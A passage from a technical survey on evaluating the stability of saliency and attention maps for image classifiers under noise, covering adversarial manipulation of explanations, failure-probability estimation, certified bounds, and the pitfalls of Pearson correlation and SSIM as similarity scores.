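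$$\arg\max_k f_k(x) = \arg\max_k f_k(x')$$

The retention rate is the share of pairs that pass. If a study does not report it, readers cannot tell how many images its average covers.

The filter is crude because it ignores the model's confidence. Suppose the probability of "cat" falls from 0.95 to 0.40 while "dog" rises to 0.35 and "fox" to 0.25. The pair passes, although the model's output has changed a great deal. In another image, "cat" falls from 0.51 to 0.49 and "dog" rises from 0.49 to 0.51. That pair fails, although the output hardly moved. The prediction assumption behind the test is about similar decisions, and the first pair is a poor example of them. A stricter filter also requires that no class probability change by more than a small amount *τ*, such as 0.05:

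$$\max_k |p_k(x') - p_k(x)| \le \tau$$

Plotting each pair's map score against its change in probability is better still, because it shows whether the maps change most for the pairs whose output changes most.

Filtering also tends to remove images that the model was unsure about. If 980 of 1,000 images pass at a radius of 2 levels and 700 pass at 16, the average score at 16 comes from an easier set of images and could even be higher than the average at 2. To compare radii fairly, one can score only the images that pass at every radius.

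### Consistency and responsiveness

Some researchers also score pairs with a changed prediction, since these contain information too. *COSE* (2023) defines consistency as the average SSIM between maps when the prediction stays the same, and bases sensitivity on 1 − SSIM when a change to the input or the model changes the prediction. It alters images by data augmentation, the transformations that developers routinely apply to training images. If a transformation moves the contents of the image, the metric reverses the movement in the map before comparing.

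Sarkar, Bora and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Noise Robustness of Class Activation Maps*, made a similar proposal for the family of heat maps that includes Grad-CAM. Their procedure divides the original image into segments of similar appearance, averages the map within each segment and ranks the segments. It then keeps the same segments for the noisy image and compares the two rankings by rank-biased overlap (RBO), which gives more weight to agreement near the top:

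$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|\text{top } d \text{ of both rankings}|}{d}, \qquad p = 0.9$$

Consistency is the median RBO over the pairs that keep their class. For responsiveness, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from the RBO alone whether the class had changed, and measured the area under its ROC curve. This is the probability that the classifier ranks a random pair with a changed class above a random pair without one, so 0.5 is chance. The final score is the product of the two:

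$$\text{robustness} = \text{consistency} \times \text{responsiveness}$$

Sarkar and colleagues define consistency as stability while the predicted probability is unchanged, but their algorithm checks only the predicted class. Like the simple filter, it can therefore miss changes in probability that leave the class the same.

They tested six methods on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, using 1,000 images from each of five datasets. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, had the highest scores. With Gaussian noise on ImageNet photographs, it scored 0.468 on the transformer, against 0.412 for Grad-CAM and 0.236 for EigenCAM. EigenCAM builds its map from the main pattern in the network's activations and ignores the predicted class. Its maps looked almost the same under every kind of noise, even when the class changed. Using other rank correlations instead of RBO, or segmenting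 the images differently, barely changed the ranking of the methods.

EigenCAM's score fell sharply as the noise increased, which is the most relevant result for a test with small noise. On a convolutional network, it fell from 0.650 with Gaussian noise of variance 0.0005 (a standard deviation of about 6 levels if pixels run from 0 to 1) to 0.215 at a variance of 0.006 (about 20 levels). Grad-CAM++ only fell from 0.435 to 0.419. Sarkar and colleagues explain that light noise rarely changes the class, so a map that never changes looks best, and that its failure to respond shows up only under stronger noise.

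The explanation is sensible, but the scores don't entirely fit it. Each score is the product of two numbers that are at most 1, so it can't exceed either of them. A score of 0.650 therefore implies a responsiveness of at least 0.65, which is surprising for a map that ignores the class. The scores for medium and high noise are also identical to three decimal places for every method and type of noise, although the variance of the Gaussian noise rose from 0.006 to 0.01. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain.

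Under light noise, perhaps 10 pairs in 1,000 change class, so responsiveness depends entirely on those 10. Responsiveness can also be high when the map has no connection to the decision. Noise may disturb a dim, low-contrast photograph more than a sharp one, which makes both its class and its map more likely to change. Comparing different noise draws on the same image, some of which change the class and some of which don't, would remove most of this problem.

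### Random noise and chosen noise

So far the noise has been random. Searching the ball for the worst change, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's Lipschitz estimate does, can give a very different result because the input has so many dimensions. Suppose a map is sensitive to change in one direction in the space of 150,528 pixel values. A chosen change of length 7.0 can lie entirely in that direction, while random uniform noise of the same length spreads over all directions and typically has a component of about 0.018 in that one. If the map responds linearly, the chosen change moves it about 388 times as far as the noise typically does.

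Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, first applied this kind of search to explanations. They looked for the noise within an ℓ∞ ball that changed a heat map most while the predicted class stayed the same, and used random noise of exactly ±*ε* per pixel as the baseline. For three gradient-based methods on photographs, they found invisible changes that shifted the map dramatically to other parts of the image. They worried about the practical consequences, for example when a doctor uses a map to choose a biopsy site.

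Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) went further in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* and made the map match a target they chose. For example, they could give a photograph of a dog the heat map of a cat. This worked for six explanation methods, with 100 images each. They kept the model's whole output nearly constant, with a median change on the order of 0.001, so these pairs would pass even the stricter filter on probabilities.

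The geometric explanation is easiest to picture on a hillside. Someone who walks along a contour line stays at the same height, and the steepest way up is always at a right angle to the line. Where the contour bends sharply, a few steps are enough to swing that direction around. A gradient map records the steepest direction for the class score. Dombrowski and colleagues proved, for networks with smooth activation functions, that the change in the normalized gradient between two images with the same output is at most

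$$\|h(x) - h(x')\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d_g(x, x')$$

where *λ*<sub>max</sub> is the strongest curvature of the surface of constant output near the image and *d<sub>g</sub>* is the distance along that surface. Rounding off the sharp corners in the network's activation functions reduces the curvature, and doing so while computing the explanation largely restored the original maps.

The gradient at the manipulated image is still the model's true gradient there, so this kind of instability may correctly reflect a sharply curved model rather than an error in the explanation method. The argument is relevant to gradient-based maps computed from transformers, but it doesn't apply directly to raw attention weights or rollout, which don't use gradients.

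### SAFARI: searching for rare failures

*SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) measures both how bad the worst map in a ball is and how often random noise produces a bad one. It distinguishes two kinds of misinterpretation, one where the map changes but the class doesn't, and one where the class changes but the map doesn't. It uses Pearson correlation to decide whether two maps count as the same, with cutoffs discussed in the next section. A test that discards every pair with a changed class can only find failures of the first kind.

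They search for the worst case with a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. It starts with 1,000 random noisy copies of an image inside the ball. Each copy gets a fitness value:

$$\mathcal{F}(x') = I_c \cdot \mathfrak{D}\big(g(x), g(x')\big)$$

Here *g* is the map, 𝔇 is the difference between the two maps (1 divided by their correlation), and *I<sub>c</sub>* is 1 if the class is unchanged and −1 if it has changed. Copies with very different maps and the same class are the fittest. The fitter a copy is, the more likely the algorithm is to pick it as a parent. The algorithm swaps half of the parents' pixel values to produce offspring, alters a few values at random, and repeats this for 500 rounds. To find copies with the same map but a different class, it first selects for copies close to a change of class. Once more than half of the copies have changed class, it selects for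 maps that resemble the original. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so it works with any kind of map.

To estimate how often random noise causes a failure, they use subset simulation, which engineers developed for calculating the chance that a structure fails. It breaks a very unlikely event *F* into a series of nested events, each of which is fairly likely given the one before:

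$$P(F) = P(F_1)\prod_{i=2}^{m} P(F_i \mid F_{i-1})$$

The method draws noise at random, keeps the 10% of draws closest to failure, and starts random walks from them that may not move back out of that range. It then keeps the 10% of the new samples closest to failure and repeats the process. If it takes five such steps to reach failure, the probability of failure is about 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

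Many of these failures are too rare for plain random sampling to be practical. For handwritten digits, Huang and colleagues estimated that the average log probability of the class staying the same while the map changed was −12.25, or about 5 in a million. Subset simulation needed 15,000 samples, while plain random sampling would need 11 million for the same precision. For photographs of faces, the probability was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, and plain sampling would need almost 10¹⁵ samples. In the same comparison, however, the probability for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, was 45%, and subset simulation had no advantage.

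With 500,000 samples each, the genetic algorithm also found much larger changes in the maps than random sampling did. Measured by mean squared error, its largest change was about 6 times that of random sampling for digits (1.549 against 0.271), 72 times for CIFAR-10 and 246 times for faces.

Huang and colleagues also tested five methods on a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet. These are their averages over 20 images, with the log probabilities converted to ordinary ones:

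| Method | Lowest correlation found, same class | Chance of "same class, different map" | Highest correlation found, different class | Chance of "different class, same map" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.159 | 1 in 100 | 0.463 | below 10⁻⁴³ |
| Integrated gradients | 0.191 | 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.515 | below 10⁻⁴³ |
| Grad-CAM | 0.233 | 10⁻⁴³ | 0.944 | 10⁻³³ |
| FullGrad | 0.315 | below 10⁻⁴³ | 0.799 | 10⁻³³ |
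| Extremal perturbations | 0.126 | 1 in 75 | 0.957 | 10⁻¹⁴ |

Grad-CAM shows the contrast best. Random noise would practically never produce a substantially different map, so Grad-CAM would get an excellent score on a random-noise test. Yet the search found noisy images in the same ball that kept the same class but whose maps had an average correlation of only 0.233 with the original. It also found images that the model misclassified but whose maps had an average correlation of 0.944 with the original, so the maps would give almost no hint that the model's answer had changed. For gradient × input, about one random draw in a hundred gives a substantially different map, so a random-noise test would soon find one.

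The smallest probabilities are extrapolations, because Huang and colleagues checked subset simulation against 100 million plain random draws, which can only confirm probabilities down to roughly 10⁻⁸. The estimates stop at about 10⁻⁴³, and the average for Grad-CAM is so close to this limit that nearly every image must have reached it. The averages are taken over logarithms, which makes them geometric means, so a few images may be far more fragile than an average suggests. The researchers based the radii on how far apart images of different classes lie, using 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for faces. A smaller problem is that they give the radius for digits as 0.3 in the text and 0.1 in a table. None of the models was a transformer and none of the maps showed attention, so the results don't support definite conclusions about attention maps.

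Adversarial training teaches a model to classify images correctly even after someone has altered them to cause errors. It raised the lowest correlation for the same class from 0.08 to 0.55 for faces and from 0.02 to 0.25 for CIFAR-10. However, accuracy fell from 92% to 79% for faces and from 88% to 70% for CIFAR-10. This suggests that a stability score depends on the model as much as on the explanation method.

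Sometimes the instability comes from how the method prepares the image. LIME divides the image into segments, hides different combinations of them, and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. For images of digits, random noise had about a 69% chance of substantially changing the LIME map. When Huang and colleagues reused the original image's segments, that chance fell to around 10⁻¹⁵, so most of the instability had come from redrawing the segments.

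A random-noise test measures how much a map usually changes under a particular kind of noise. This is the right test for someone whose camera or scanner produces such noise, but it can't show that no small change would overturn the map. If 1,000 independent draws on an image produce no bad map, one can be 95% confident that the chance of a bad map is below about 0.3%, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Even a billion draws without a bad map would not rule out the Grad-CAM failures in the table. A search is also much better than random draws at finding the counterexamples that can disprove faithfulness.

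### Certified bounds

A search that finds nothing proves little, because a better one might succeed. A certified bound is a mathematical guarantee for every change within the ball. Wang and Kong (2023), in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, derived bounds for gradient-based maps. For an ℓ2 ball of radius *ε*, the map *g* changes by at most

$$\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|_2 \le \xi_{\max}\,\varepsilon$$

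where *ξ*<sub>max</sub>, the largest singular value of the map's derivative, is the fastest rate at which the map can change in any direction. Restricting the ball to images that keep their class can only tighten the bound. More than 10 million attacked images stayed within the limits that Wang and Kong calculated. However, the proof assumes that the map is linear within the ball, so it is only a guarantee if that holds. For an ℓ∞ ball, the simplest version of the bound is √*d* times looser, where *d* is the number of values in the image. At 224 by 224 pixels, this is the factor of 388 again, and Wang and Kong themselves warn that the result can be too loose to mean anything. They offer a tighter bound for such cases.

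Other guarantees rest on an assumption about the model. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) studies methods, including LIME, that remove parts of the input and record how the prediction changes. It assumes that a single Lipschitz constant *L* limits how fast the model's output can change everywhere. The same limit holds for predictions on incomplete inputs if the method replaces the removed parts with fixed values, or with values drawn from other inputs regardless of what remains. Replacements that depend on the visible parts can raise the limit, because a small change to those parts may also change what the method fills in. The paper uses these limits to bound how much the importance scores can change, so a model with a smaller constant has a tighter guarantee on its explanations.

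A later guarantee needs no assumption of linearity, but it applies to a different map. In Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, the method adds noise drawn uniformly from an ℓ2 ball of radius *r* many times and averages the resulting maps. The researchers proved a lower limit on the cosine similarity between the averaged map *h* of an image and that of any altered version within a distance *ε*:

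$$\cos\big(h(x), h(x')\big) \ge \frac{\|h(x)\|}{\sqrt{\|h(x)\|^2 + M^2\, V_U^2 / V_S^2}}$$

Here *M* is the largest size the original map can have, *V<sub>S</sub>* is the volume of the smoothing ball, and *V<sub>U</sub>* is the volume in only one of the two balls around *x* and *x′*. The guarantee gets stronger as the balls overlap more. The certificate covers the averaged map, not the raw one a user may see. Hu and colleagues use a related technique, denoised diffusion smoothing, for vision transformers.

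For large images, the guarantee requires a large smoothing radius *r*, because balls in many dimensions hardly overlap unless their centers are very close compared with their radius. For an image with 150,528 values, *r* has to be about 288 times *ε* before the two balls share half their volume. Even then, the highest cosine similarity the formula can guarantee is 0.71. For a modest *ε* of 0.5, the smoothing noise would have a standard deviation of about 0.37 per value, on a scale from 0 to 1, which would obscure most photographs. As *r* goes to infinity, the guaranteed similarity approaches 1, but in that limit the balls around any two images overlap completely, so every image has the same map.

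## Comparing the maps by Pearson correlation

Once the filter has removed the pairs with a changed class, the tester has two maps for each remaining pair and needs a number for how alike they are. Imagine a scatter plot with one point per patch, placed by the patch's weight in the original map on one axis and its weight in the noisy map on the other. Pearson correlation measures how closely these points follow a straight line. With *a<sub>j</sub>* and *b<sub>j</sub>* for the two weights of patch *j*, and *ā* and *b̄* for the averages of the two maps, it is

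$$r = \frac{\sum_j (a_j - \bar{a})(b_j - \bar{b})}{\sqrt{\sum_j (a_j - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (b_j - \bar{b})^2}}$$

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, apply this formula to attribution maps. They interpret a correlation of 1 as the highest similarity, 0 as random noise and −1 as an inverted map.

Five patches are enough for a calculation by hand. The weights in each map add up to 1, so both averages are 0.2.

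| Patch | Original | With noise | Original minus 0.2 | Noisy minus 0.2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.0300 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.0050 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.0225 |

The products add up to 0.0575. The squared deviations add up to 0.075 for the original map and 0.05 for the noisy one, so *r* = 0.0575 / √(0.075 × 0.05) = 0.94. Patch 1 contributes more than half of the numerator. Patches far from the average affect *r* most, which matters when one patch is much brighter than the rest.

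### What r leaves out

Adding a constant to every weight in a map, or multiplying every weight by a positive number, doesn't change *r*. If noise spreads half of the attention in the five-patch map evenly over the image, the weights become 0.30, 0.225, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.125. The map has lost half its contrast, but *r* is exactly 1. If 99% of the attention spread out, the weights would all lie between 0.198 and 0.202, and *r* would still be 1. A heat map with min–max scaling would also hide the loss, because it stretches both maps to the same range of colors. The loss does show in the ratio of the noisy map's standard deviation to the original's, which is 0.5 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

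The formula doesn't use the positions of the patches either. If a map has a single bright patch and the brightness moves to another patch, *r* is −0.005 whether the new patch is next to the old one or in the opposite corner. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, compared ways of scoring predictions of where people look in a picture. They point out that *r* also treats missing and surplus bright regions alike, so the score doesn't show which caused a difference.

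*r* is undefined when a map is perfectly flat, because the formula divides zero by zero. Software typically returns "not a number" for these pairs, and a script that drops them or replaces their scores with 0 or 1 changes the average without warning. A tester should report the number of undefined pairs.

Pearson correlation is defined for nearly flat maps, but it is unstable. *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (Wang and Kong, 2022) shows that the correlation *r* between such a map and a changed copy can differ drastically depending on whether a tiny change is added or subtracted. For example, if the weights are 0.201, 0.200, 0.200, 0.200 and 0.199, raising the first by 0.005 and lowering the last by 0.005 gives *r* = 1, while lowering the first and raising the last by the same amount gives *r* = −1.

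Wang and Kong prefer cosine similarity, which uses the same formula without subtracting the averages. Both altered maps then score above 0.999. But cosine similarity is close to 1 for any two nearly flat maps, even when their faint patterns are the reverse of each other. If an author has used min–max scaling to turn that faint pattern into a vivid heat map, the Pearson score of −1 is more informative, because the heat map would reverse.

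### How much noise a score allows

Suppose that the noisy map is the original plus a random amount at each patch, unrelated to the original weight. This is noise in the map, after the pixel noise has passed through the model. If the map's variance is *σ<sub>a</sub>*² and the noise's variance is *σ<sub>n</sub>*², the covariance between the two maps is *σ<sub>a</sub>*² on average, because unrelated noise adds nothing to it. The noisy map's variance is *σ<sub>a</sub>*² + *σ<sub>n</sub>*². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

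$$r = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_n^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+v}}, \qquad v = \frac{\sigma_n^2}{\sigma_a^2}$$

| Standard deviation of the noise, relative to the map's | r |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 |
| 0.25 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.45 |

Solving for *v* gives *v* = 1/*r*² − 1, so a score of 0.95 means the noise has about a third of the map's standard deviation. The formula applies to a clean map and a noisy copy. Two noisy copies have a lower correlation with each other, 1/(1 + *v*). When the noise has half the map's standard deviation, they score 0.80, while a clean map and a noisy copy score 0.89.

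The correlation depends on the size of the noise relative to the variation in the map. Noise in the weights with a standard deviation of 0.001 gives *r* = 0.89 if the map's standard deviation is 0.002, but 0.999 if it is 0.02. A model whose maps have high peaks can therefore score better than another model even if noise disturbs the weights of both by the same amount.

### One dominant patch

A sink patch is an extreme case of this. In a map of 196 patches, for example, one sink might hold half of the attention, while the other 195 patches have a mean weight of 0.0026 and a standard deviation of 0.002. Randomly reordering those 195 weights would destroy everything the map showed about the rest of the image.

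The average weight is 1/196, or 0.0051, so the sink's squared deviation is about 0.2449. The squared deviations of the other 195 patches add up to only 0.0020, and just 0.00078 of that (195 × 0.002²) comes from differences among them. On average, shuffling removes only this last amount from the numerator:

$$r \approx 1 - \frac{0.00078}{0.2470} \approx 0.997$$

Rearranging the 195 weights cannot bring *r* below 0.993. If the tester leaves out the sink, *r* is typically within 0.07 of 0.

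A sink is a statistical outlier. *User's guide to correlation coefficients* (Akoglu, 2018), an article for medical readers, recommends correlating ranks instead of values when data contain outliers. Spearman rank correlation replaces each weight with its rank and then applies the Pearson formula. In the five-patch example, patches 2 and 3 swap ranks, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.90. Top-*k* overlap is a simpler measure, the share of the *k* brightest patches that both maps have in common. In the same example, it is 0.5 for *k* = 2.

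The next table shows all three measures for the sink map and for a second map, in which an object covers 20 patches with weights of about 0.04 each. Shuffling keeps these 20 weights in place and randomly reorders the small weights of the 176 background patches (mean 0.0011, standard deviation 0.0005). The values are averages over many shuffles.

| Change | Pearson | Spearman | Top-20 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
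| Sink unchanged, other 195 patches shuffled | 0.997 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Object unchanged, other 176 patches shuffled | 0.998 | 0.28 | 1.00 |

Spearman correlation reveals the first change but exaggerates the second, because it gives the order of the faintest background patches as much weight as that of the brightest ones. Top-20 overlap works well in both cases, but only because 20 is a suitable *k* here. The sink map would have a perfect overlap with *k* = 1, and two unrelated maps would share half their top patches by chance with *k* = 98. A tester should therefore fix *k* in advance and report the overlap alongside *r*.

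### Measured disagreements

Pearson and rank correlation also disagree on real maps. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, built a transformer in which each patch contributes separately to the class score, and used these contributions as the map. To check that the map depended on what the model had learned, they replaced the model's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the classification layer, and correlated the new maps with the original. Randomizing the classification layer lowered the rank correlation more steeply than the Pearson correlation. Both values were below 0.5 and leveled off as the randomization continued.

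Anyone using only the Pearson correlation would have concluded that more of the map was preserved. A few large contributions that stayed in place could produce this gap between the scores, as in the sink example, but Jeanneret and colleagues did not test this explanation.

*An approach based on class activation maps* (2025) reports the opposite pattern. It compared heat maps from networks trained with different data augmentations, and the Pearson correlations were lower on average than the Spearman correlations. This can happen when the order of the regions stays the same but their relative brightness changes. For example, doubling all the scaled matches that enter a softmax squares every weight and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Doing this to the original five-patch map keeps the order, so the Spearman correlation stays at 1, but *r* falls to 0.97.

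A low rank correlation may also mean only that the explanation method produces noisy maps. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) proves that, as long as the ranks in two maps are not negatively related, their expected Spearman correlation is lowest when the ranks are unrelated, as they are in random noise.

### Enlarged maps and p-values

Statistical software often prints a p-value next to *r*. This is the probability of finding a correlation at least as strong if the two maps were unrelated. It comes from the statistic

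$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

where *n* is the number of independent observations. For two 14 by 14 maps with *r* = 0.10, taking *n* as 196 gives *t* = 1.4 and a p-value of about 0.16, which is no evidence of a relation. After nearest-neighbor enlargement to 224 by 224 pixels, *r* is still 0.10, but the software counts 50,176 observations, so *t* is 22.5 and the p-value is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Even 196 is too generous a count, because neighboring patches tend to have similar weights.

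A correct p-value wouldn't help much either. It tests whether the maps are entirely unrelated, and two maps that one model computed from nearly the same image are almost certainly related. Akoglu warns against confusing significance with strength. In one group of patients, the correlation between systolic and diastolic blood pressure was 0.64, and the correlation between diastolic pressure and age was 0.31. Both had p-values below 0.0001, but Akoglu calls the second correlation weak.

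Bilinear interpolation changes *r* because it cuts the variance of patch-level noise to about 4/9. If a map consists of a broad pattern, which interpolation mostly preserves, and the noise has half the map's standard deviation, then *v*, the ratio of their variances, falls from 0.25 to 0.11. This raises *r* from 0.89 to 0.95, although the map is no more stable. The effect reverses if the map consists of fine detail and the change is broad, such as a drift of attention from left to right. Then *v* can rise from 0.25 to 0.56, which lowers *r* to 0.80. Computing *r* on the original grid avoids both distortions.

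### The thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6

Huang and colleagues needed cutoffs to decide when a map had changed. They quote a rule of thumb that two maps are inconsistent if their correlation is below 0.4 and consistent if it is above 0.6, with values in between left undecided. The failure probabilities in their SAFARI results depend on these cutoffs, and the researchers say the right values may vary from case to case.

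They cite Akoglu's article for the rule, but it isn't there. The article instead compares three naming schemes, which disagree:

| r | Psychology | Political science | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | strong | very strong | moderate |
| 0.6 | moderate | strong | moderate |
| 0.4 | moderate | strong | fair |
| 0.3 | weak | moderate | fair |

Akoglu concludes that there are no absolute rules. The two cutoffs match a five-band scale in *Data-driven approaches for predicting mechanical properties and determining processing parameters*, a study of nylon parts made by laser sintering. On that scale, correlations from 0.2 to 0.4 are weak and those from 0.6 to 0.8 are strong. Huang and colleagues may have had a similar scale in mind, but their appendix uses a different one, on which 0.5 already counts as strong.

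Such scales reflect the correlations that are usual in a field. *A global drought dataset for Multivariate Composite Drought Index (MCDI)* counts values from 0.5 as strong because correlations between drought indices commonly lie between 0.3 and 0.5. Drought indices, or blood pressure and age, are different quantities that may be unrelated. Two attention maps of one image are more like two readings from the same instrument, so the standard should be higher. By the noise formula, a map can reach 0.6 even when the noise's standard deviation is a third larger than the map's own.

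For repeated readings, Akoglu describes Lin's concordance coefficient, which also penalizes shifts and changes of scale:

$$\rho_c = \frac{2\,\sigma_{ab}}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + (\bar{a} - \bar{b})^2}$$

Here *σ<sub>ab</sub>* is the covariance of the two maps. The map that lost half its contrast scores 0.80 instead of 1. Akoglu's article includes one scale on which anything below 0.90 is poor and another on which values above 0.8 are excellent, so the choice of threshold remains open even with a better coefficient.

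Baselines are more useful than verbal labels for interpreting a correlation. Bylinskii and colleagues scored several simple predictions against maps of where people had looked in 300 photographs. A single viewer's map had an average correlation of 0.53 with the map for all viewers. A blob in the center of every photograph scored 0.38, and the viewing map of a different photograph scored 0.20. Under the 0.4 and 0.6 rule, the single viewer's map would count as undecided, and the center blob, which ignores the photograph's content, would fall just below that category.

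Typical correlations also depend on the model. Nieradzik and colleagues compared the maps that different explanation methods produced for each of 1,000 ImageNet images. The average correlation was 0.48 for one convolutional network and 0.22 for another.

For attention maps, the baseline can be far above 0.6. If two unrelated photographs have equally strong sinks in the same place, the earlier calculation gives a correlation of about 0.997 between their maps. A score of 0.95 for noisy copies would be lower than that, so a threshold needs a comparison with maps of other images.

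### Training a model for a high correlation

Pearson correlation has also served as a training target. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2020), in *FAR*, penalized a model during training if a small change to an image altered its map. For each image *x*, a search looks for the altered copy *x̃* within a small ball that changes the map most, and the training minimizes

$$\text{loss}(x) + \lambda \max_{\|\tilde{x}-x\|_\infty < \epsilon} \left(1 - \frac{r+1}{2}\right)$$

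The first term is the ordinary classification loss, and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is 0 when the maps have a correlation of 1, and 1 when one map is the inverse of the other. The maps were integrated gradients, which combine the model's gradients along a path from a black image to the real one.

Ivankay and colleagues mainly wanted to preserve the order of the pixels. Rank measures change in jumps, which makes them unsuitable for gradient-based training, so the researchers used Pearson correlation as a substitute. They then evaluated the models by top-*k* overlap and Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pixel pairs in the same order in both maps minus the share in the opposite order. The results for handwritten digits were:

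| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Top-50 overlap | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 12.1% | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| With the map penalty | 98.4% | 0.0% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| With the map penalty and classification of altered images | 98.7% | 77.1% | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The last two models have almost equally stable maps, but small, deliberately chosen changes to the images altered the prediction every time for the first of the two and less than a quarter of the time for the second. A stable map therefore doesn't imply a stable prediction.

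When a model has been trained with a penalty for differences between two maps, a high *r* mainly confirms that the training worked. The penalty doesn't measure whether the highlighted pixels affect the output. A later test with random noise would also be easier than the training, which searched for the most damaging changes. Because the training alters the model itself, the model's reasoning may have become steadier, but *r* doesn't measure this.

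Evaluating with different measures made the experiment less circular, but the test was still close to the training conditions because Ivankay and colleagues used a similar search with the same settings for training and evaluation. Wang and Kong later tested the penalty with a search of 200 steps instead of 7. They added it to TRADES, a training method that makes predictions harder to attack. The top-*k* overlap rose from 36% to 52% for digits but fell from 78% to 71% for the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Wang and Kong were promoting a rival penalty based on cosine similarity, which reached 56% and 80% in the same comparison.

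## Comparing the maps by structural similarity

Unlike Pearson correlation, the structural similarity index (SSIM) depends on where the patches lie and on changes in brightness and contrast. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004) designed it in *Image Quality Assessment* to predict how good a distorted photograph looks to people.

### The formula

Within a window, write *μ<sub>a</sub>* and *μ<sub>b</sub>* for the averages of the two maps, *σ<sub>a</sub>* and *σ<sub>b</sub>* for their standard deviations and *σ<sub>ab</sub>* for their covariance. SSIM multiplies three terms, for luminance, contrast and structure:

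$$l = 1 - \frac{(\mu_a-\mu_b)^2}{\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1}, \qquad c = 1 - \frac{(\sigma_a-\sigma_b)^2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2}, \qquad s = \frac{\sigma_{ab}+C_3}{\sigma_a\sigma_b+C_3}$$

The luminance term is 1 when the averages match, and the contrast term is 1 when the standard deviations match. The structure term compares the patterns. Without *C*₃ it is the Pearson correlation within the window, as *Understanding SSIM* (2020) points out. Wang and colleagues set *C*₃ to half of *C*₂. With each term written as a single fraction, the product then simplifies to

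$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + C_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2)}$$

The constants keep the fractions stable when the averages or variances are close to zero. They are *C*₁ = (0.01*L*)² and *C*₂ = (0.03*L*)², where *L* is the data range, the difference between the highest and lowest possible values. *L* is 255 for ordinary digital photographs and 1 for images with values from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues called the factors 0.01 and 0.03 "somewhat arbitrary" and found that changing them made little difference in their experiments.

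The window measures 11 by 11 pixels and gives the most weight to its center, following a Gaussian curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels. It moves across the image pixel by pixel, and the final score is the average over all positions. Identical images score 1, and the lowest possible score is just above −1.

We can treat the five-patch maps from the previous section as a single window with equal weights. Their averages are equal, so the luminance term is 1. With *L* = 1, the contrast term is 0.98 and the structure term 0.94, which gives an SSIM of 0.92. This is lower than the Pearson correlation of 0.94 because the noisy map has lower contrast.

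### From photographs to heat maps

SSIM is based on the assumption that human vision mainly extracts structure from a scene. In one example from Wang and colleagues, five distorted copies of a photograph of a boat had the same mean squared error, but the copy with stretched contrast had an SSIM score of 0.92 and the heavily compressed one 0.69. They also tested SSIM on 344 compressed versions of 29 photographs. Viewers, mostly male college students, rated the quality of each version from "Bad" to "Excellent", and SSIM predicted their ratings better than three other measures did.

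Wang and colleagues suggested that the index could compare any two signals, and others soon applied it to explanations. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues used it to compare heat maps before and after randomizing a model's weights. Dombrowski and colleagues used it, along with Pearson correlation and mean squared error, to measure how closely their manipulated maps matched the targets. In *On the Similarity of Deep Learning Representations Across Didactic and Adversarial Examples* (2020), Douglas and Vasheghani Farahani called their test on noisy brain scans relevance structural similarity analysis. In 1,000 scans, half from people with ADHD, they found layer-wise relevance propagation more stable than LIME.

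Applying SSIM to heat maps carries over assumptions about photographs. One is that relative changes matter more than absolute ones, as is roughly true for human vision. The luminance term is 0.98 whether a window's average rises from 0.05 to 0.06 or from 0.5 to 0.6, although the second change involves ten times as much attention. Another assumption is that every window deserves equal weight, even though most windows in a heat map with one small highlight contain only background.

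The link between SSIM and human perception is disputed even for photographs. *Understanding SSIM* reports that a black image and a dark gray one (level 26 of 255) score almost 0 when compared, while some pairs of brighter grays that are easy to tell apart score high. The paper also found no scientific support for the idea that a correlation coefficient matches what people perceive as structure.

Some researchers have carried over the rating scale as well. In *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, Sriram and Conati (2023) chose 0.99 as the cutoff for calling two heat maps similar. That is the lower limit of "Excellent" on a five-band scale that they credit to Wang and colleagues. People's ratings of compressed photographs at 0.99 don't show how much two heat maps can differ at that score.

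### Why unrelated maps can score 0.99

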